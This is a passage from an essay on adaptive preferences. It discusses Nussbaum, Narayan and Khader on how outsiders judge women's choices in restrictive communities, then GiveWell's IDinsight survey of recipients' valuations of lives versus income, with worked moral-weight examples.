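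The women's failure to complain shows only that we can't rely on complaints, not which ten things belong on a list, and Nussbaum argues separately for her choices. She treats people's desires as further support, because she expects the list to largely match what people want once they are informed and no longer afraid.

The women's approval of the programme is some evidence of this, because they had lived both with and without the changes. A sceptic could still compare them with Mary, who would have liked whichever health plan an administrator gave her, especially since the programme was designed to change how the women saw their lives. But Mary never tried the other plan, and clean water serves goals that the women presumably had all along, such as keeping their children alive.

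### Prisoners, dupes and bargainers

In *Minds of Their Own* (Narayan 2002), the Indian philosopher Uma Narayan argues that Western feminists often imagine women in other countries in one of two ways. The "prisoner of patriarchy" hates every restriction and obeys only because someone forces her to, while the "dupe of patriarchy" accepts all her culture's values without question. An observer who sees a prisoner is projecting, because he assumes the woman feels exactly as he would. One who sees a dupe makes the opposite mistake and assumes she has no thoughts he could recognise.

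Narayan compares these images with what anthropologists heard from women of the Pirzada community, Sufi Muslims in Delhi who live in partial seclusion and veil in public. The women complained that the burqa made them faint in hot weather and that they tripped into drains because they couldn't see. They joked that the burqa made them look like water buffaloes. They knew that seclusion had deprived them of an education, and called themselves "frogs in a well".

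They also had reasons to veil. For many of them the burqa was part of who they were, and they would have felt more uncomfortable without it than in it. It showed their modesty and their standing among other Muslims. A woman in a hurry could wear it over her old housework clothes. Some told their husbands they were going to the bazaar but went to the cinema with a friend, and a husband who passed his wife in the street wouldn't recognise her. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, adds that the women depended partly on income from a shrine, which attracted visitors partly because the women were visibly pure.

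Narayan says that such women are "bargaining with patriarchy". They choose a bundle of wanted and unwanted things, and they lack the power to take only the parts they want. An outsider who sees only the veil could easily conclude that they want to be veiled, or that they don't know any better.

These women are a good counterexample to the idea that women in restrictive communities don't think critically about those communities. They don't show that adaptive preferences are rare, since they are one small community, and Jayamma doesn't seem to have been bargaining over her wages. Narayan herself stresses how much women differ. She also suggests that people may see an obvious restriction more clearly than a subtle one, so a woman pressured to accept an arranged marriage may understand her situation better than someone who thinks she diets and wears make-up purely to please herself.

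Narayan opposes using the law to free women from such practices. She asks readers to imagine police chasing women who wear make-up and scrubbing their faces. For the purpose of limiting state coercion, she would treat a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult without serious impairments and nobody has literally forced her, even if she is under heavy social pressure. A government could still help by protecting women's rights and giving them access to schools and jobs, which would let them keep the parts of a practice they want and reject the rest.

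Outsiders can also misjudge what limits other people's choices. In *Religion, Power, and Place*, an account of three Muslim women in Old Delhi, Menon argues that people who blame Islam for limiting such women's lives overlook the political and economic causes of the women's insecurity.

### Finding out by asking

The American philosopher Serene Khader accepts that adaptive preferences exist, but thinks outsiders find too many of them. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out three mistakes these outsiders make.

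Outsiders may mistake making the best of a bad situation for wanting it. They may also overlook a trade-off that someone else has imposed. In Khader's example, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband despite the danger of HIV. She cares about her health, but if she refused, she could lose his income and her physical safety. Outsiders may also take an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation, as the visitor does if he looks at the bare room and never asks about the temple.

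For Khader, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and if we believe they might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader thinks people with such preferences still care about their own good. They usually fail to want what is good for them only in some parts of their lives, and an aid worker can build on the concern for themselves that they show in other parts. For example, a woman who eats last and least may still hide money from her husband for her own use.

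The aid worker should bring only a vague idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people she wants to help. She should do this partly out of respect and partly because they know how a change would affect them. A campaign that closed the Pirzada shrine for the sake of women's equality would leave the Pirzada women poorer. Khader points out that banning beauty practices could also harm disabled women who use them to resist being treated as invisible or sexless. She also thinks people are less likely to join a reform that would require them to give up a great deal.

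The aid worker's idea of flourishing starts as an external standard, though a conversation can correct it. Khader's definition also depends on what "we believe" might persuade somebody, so an aid worker who never asks could call almost any preference adaptive. Khader admits that some people don't want to flourish even after deliberating, and that her theory has trouble with them. The reviewer objects to Khader's denial that adaptive preferences show a lack of autonomy. Part of her argument is that treating people as lacking autonomy leads to disrespectful policies, but that doesn't prove that they are autonomous.

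### Telling a bargain from an adapted preference

A woman who veils as part of a bargain behaves just like one whose preferences have adapted. They differ in what they would choose if they could keep the benefits of veiling without the veil. Suppose someone could guarantee Salma, a Pirzada woman, the same income and respect from her neighbours if she stopped veiling. If she would gladly take the veil off, she has been making a bargain. If she would keep it on only because she stopped wanting to go without it once she learned she never could, her preference is adapted. She might also keep it on because veiling matters to her faith, and would matter however many options she had.

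Nobody can make Salma that offer, but an outsider can ask about parts of the bundle. A bargainer can usually say what she dislikes and what she gets in return. She can also say what she would want for her daughter, which may reveal a wish she has given up for herself. The outsider should ask when no husband or official is listening and when the outsider isn't handing out money.

These questions work less well for someone like Jayamma, who might truthfully say she had no complaints. It would help for her to see another life up close. In Nussbaum's book, Lila Datania, a vegetable seller who made videos for a union of self-employed women in Ahmedabad, says that poor women who watched others like themselves working as health workers thought they could learn to do it too. If Jayamma saw women at another kiln win promotion and still had no interest, that would be better evidence of what she wants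 than her lack of complaints.

The best evidence comes from people who have lived both ways and can safely go back. If Salma spent two years in a town where nobody minded whether she veiled, and then took up the veil again, it would be hard to call her preference adaptive. If she stayed unveiled, she might just have adapted to the town, but she could still compare the two lives better than an observer who has lived only one.

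Real cases are often mixed. Vasanti's attitude to the abuse changed after her husband had a vasectomy, which ended her hopes of having children with him. While she still had those hopes, she may have been partly bargaining. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a thesis on Khader's categories, discusses a mother who can't feed her daughter and believes that the girl will survive only if she marries a man with money, and argues that such forced choices are not adaptive preferences. That seems right, since the mother needs food rather than someone to change her mind about child marriage.

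### A television before more food

Donors face the same uncertainty when people who seem short of necessities spend money on something else. In *Poor Economics* (2011), the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo describe a man in a remote Moroccan village who told them he would buy more food if he had more money, and better-tasting food if he had even more. They were starting to feel sorry for his family when they noticed a television, a satellite dish and a DVD player. They asked why he had bought these if his family didn't have enough to eat, and he laughed and said that television was more important than food.

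His answers are consistent. He already had the television, so food could well be the next thing he wanted. He may also have known how dull the village was, which his visitors had overlooked. He had found about a hundred days of paid work that year, which left him a lot of time to fill.

A donor could still think he had made a mistake, but she would need to say what kind. If he didn't know that his children were too thin to grow properly, she could tell him. If he knew and bought the television anyway, she might object on the children's behalf, but that would be a moral objection. His preference might be adaptive if he had given up on ever eating well, but he had just said he wanted more food. Most likely, he wanted both the television and more food but ranked them differently than his visitors expected.

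### Asking recipients about life and money

Charities have to rank such goods for thousands of people at once. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, compares programmes that save lives with programmes that make poor people richer. Its staff used to rely on "moral weights" based on their own reasoning and on studies of other, less relevant populations. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask people like those its charities serve about their preferences. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* presents the results.

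According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*, GiveWell needed to compare the value of preventing a death with that of doubling one person's consumption for a year, and the value of preventing the death of a child under five with that of preventing an older person's death. IDinsight tried out several methods in Kwale County, Kenya, and then planned 1,800 interviews, 450 in each of four areas of Kenya and Ghana. IDinsight (2019) also planned 200 more interviews about people's moral reasoning, incomes and grasp of the facts, and an online survey of Americans for comparison.

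IDinsight's *Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions* gives examples of the questions. One asked how much a household would pay for a vaccine that cut a child's risk of dying from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Another asked people to choose between a programme that saved children under five and one that saved adults aged 20 to 40.

Researchers can turn an answer to the vaccine question into a value for a life by dividing the payment by the reduction in risk. If a family would pay $45, for example, the value is

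45 / (0.010 − 0.001) = $5,000.

The people surveyed valued saving lives more highly, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell had assumed. IDinsight's *Save a life or give cash* reports that the value was also higher than researchers would have predicted from similar data from rich countries. Respondents also valued saving young children more than saving older children or adults. Going by what they said, a donor who assumed that very poor people care most about money would have been wrong about these respondents.

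However, nobody had to pay for the vaccine, and people may name a price they wouldn't actually pay. They may also find small risks hard to think about. If the same family would offer $45 for a vaccine that only cut the risk from 10 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the implied value of a life would jump to 45 / 0.005 = $9,000, although the family's feelings about the child hadn't changed. A poor family might also offer very little because it has little money. And most people would be uncomfortable telling an interviewer that they would rather have cash than save somebody's child.

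There is some evidence that such doubts matter. *Spring Cleaning* (2011), by the economist Michael Kremer and colleagues, describes an experiment that protected springs in rural Kenya from contamination and measured how much further families would walk for the cleaner water. Judging by their walking, families valued clean water much less than they said they did when asked. But walking isn't a perfect measure either, because a mother who doesn't know that dirty water causes her child's diarrhoea won't walk further to prevent it, however much she loves the child.

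GiveWell used the survey without treating it as decisive. The weights in GiveWell (2020) put slightly more value on young children relative to people over five than the old ones had, but hardly changed the value of preventing a death relative to raising consumption. Donors' preferences counted for 60% of the new weights, the survey for 30% and the staff's views for 10%. Suppose that donors and staff thought preventing a death was worth 100 times as much as doubling someone's consumption for a year, and that recipients thought it was worth 150 times as much. The combined figure would be

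0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 150 + 0.1 × 100 = 115.

This is mostly an external standard. Donors can say that the money is theirs and that, as Scanlon's monument example suggests, nobody has to pay for everything another person wants. That is a good reason to let donors choose which causes they support, but a weaker reason to trust their estimate of how much a Ghanaian family would give up to protect a child.

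Relying entirely on the recipients' values would also leave some problems unresolved. Someone who chooses between saving toddlers and saving adults is mostly judging other people's lives, and the toddlers can't answer the survey. An average of the recipients' answers would still be an outside standard for anyone who disagreed with it, as the most popular weights in Flanders were for the minority there.

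A charity could avoid averages by giving people cash, which each family could spend according to its own ranking. The man in Morocco could buy his television, and his neighbour could buy a goat. But a mother who would rather have the vaccine than the money can't buy it if no clinic within walking distance has it.
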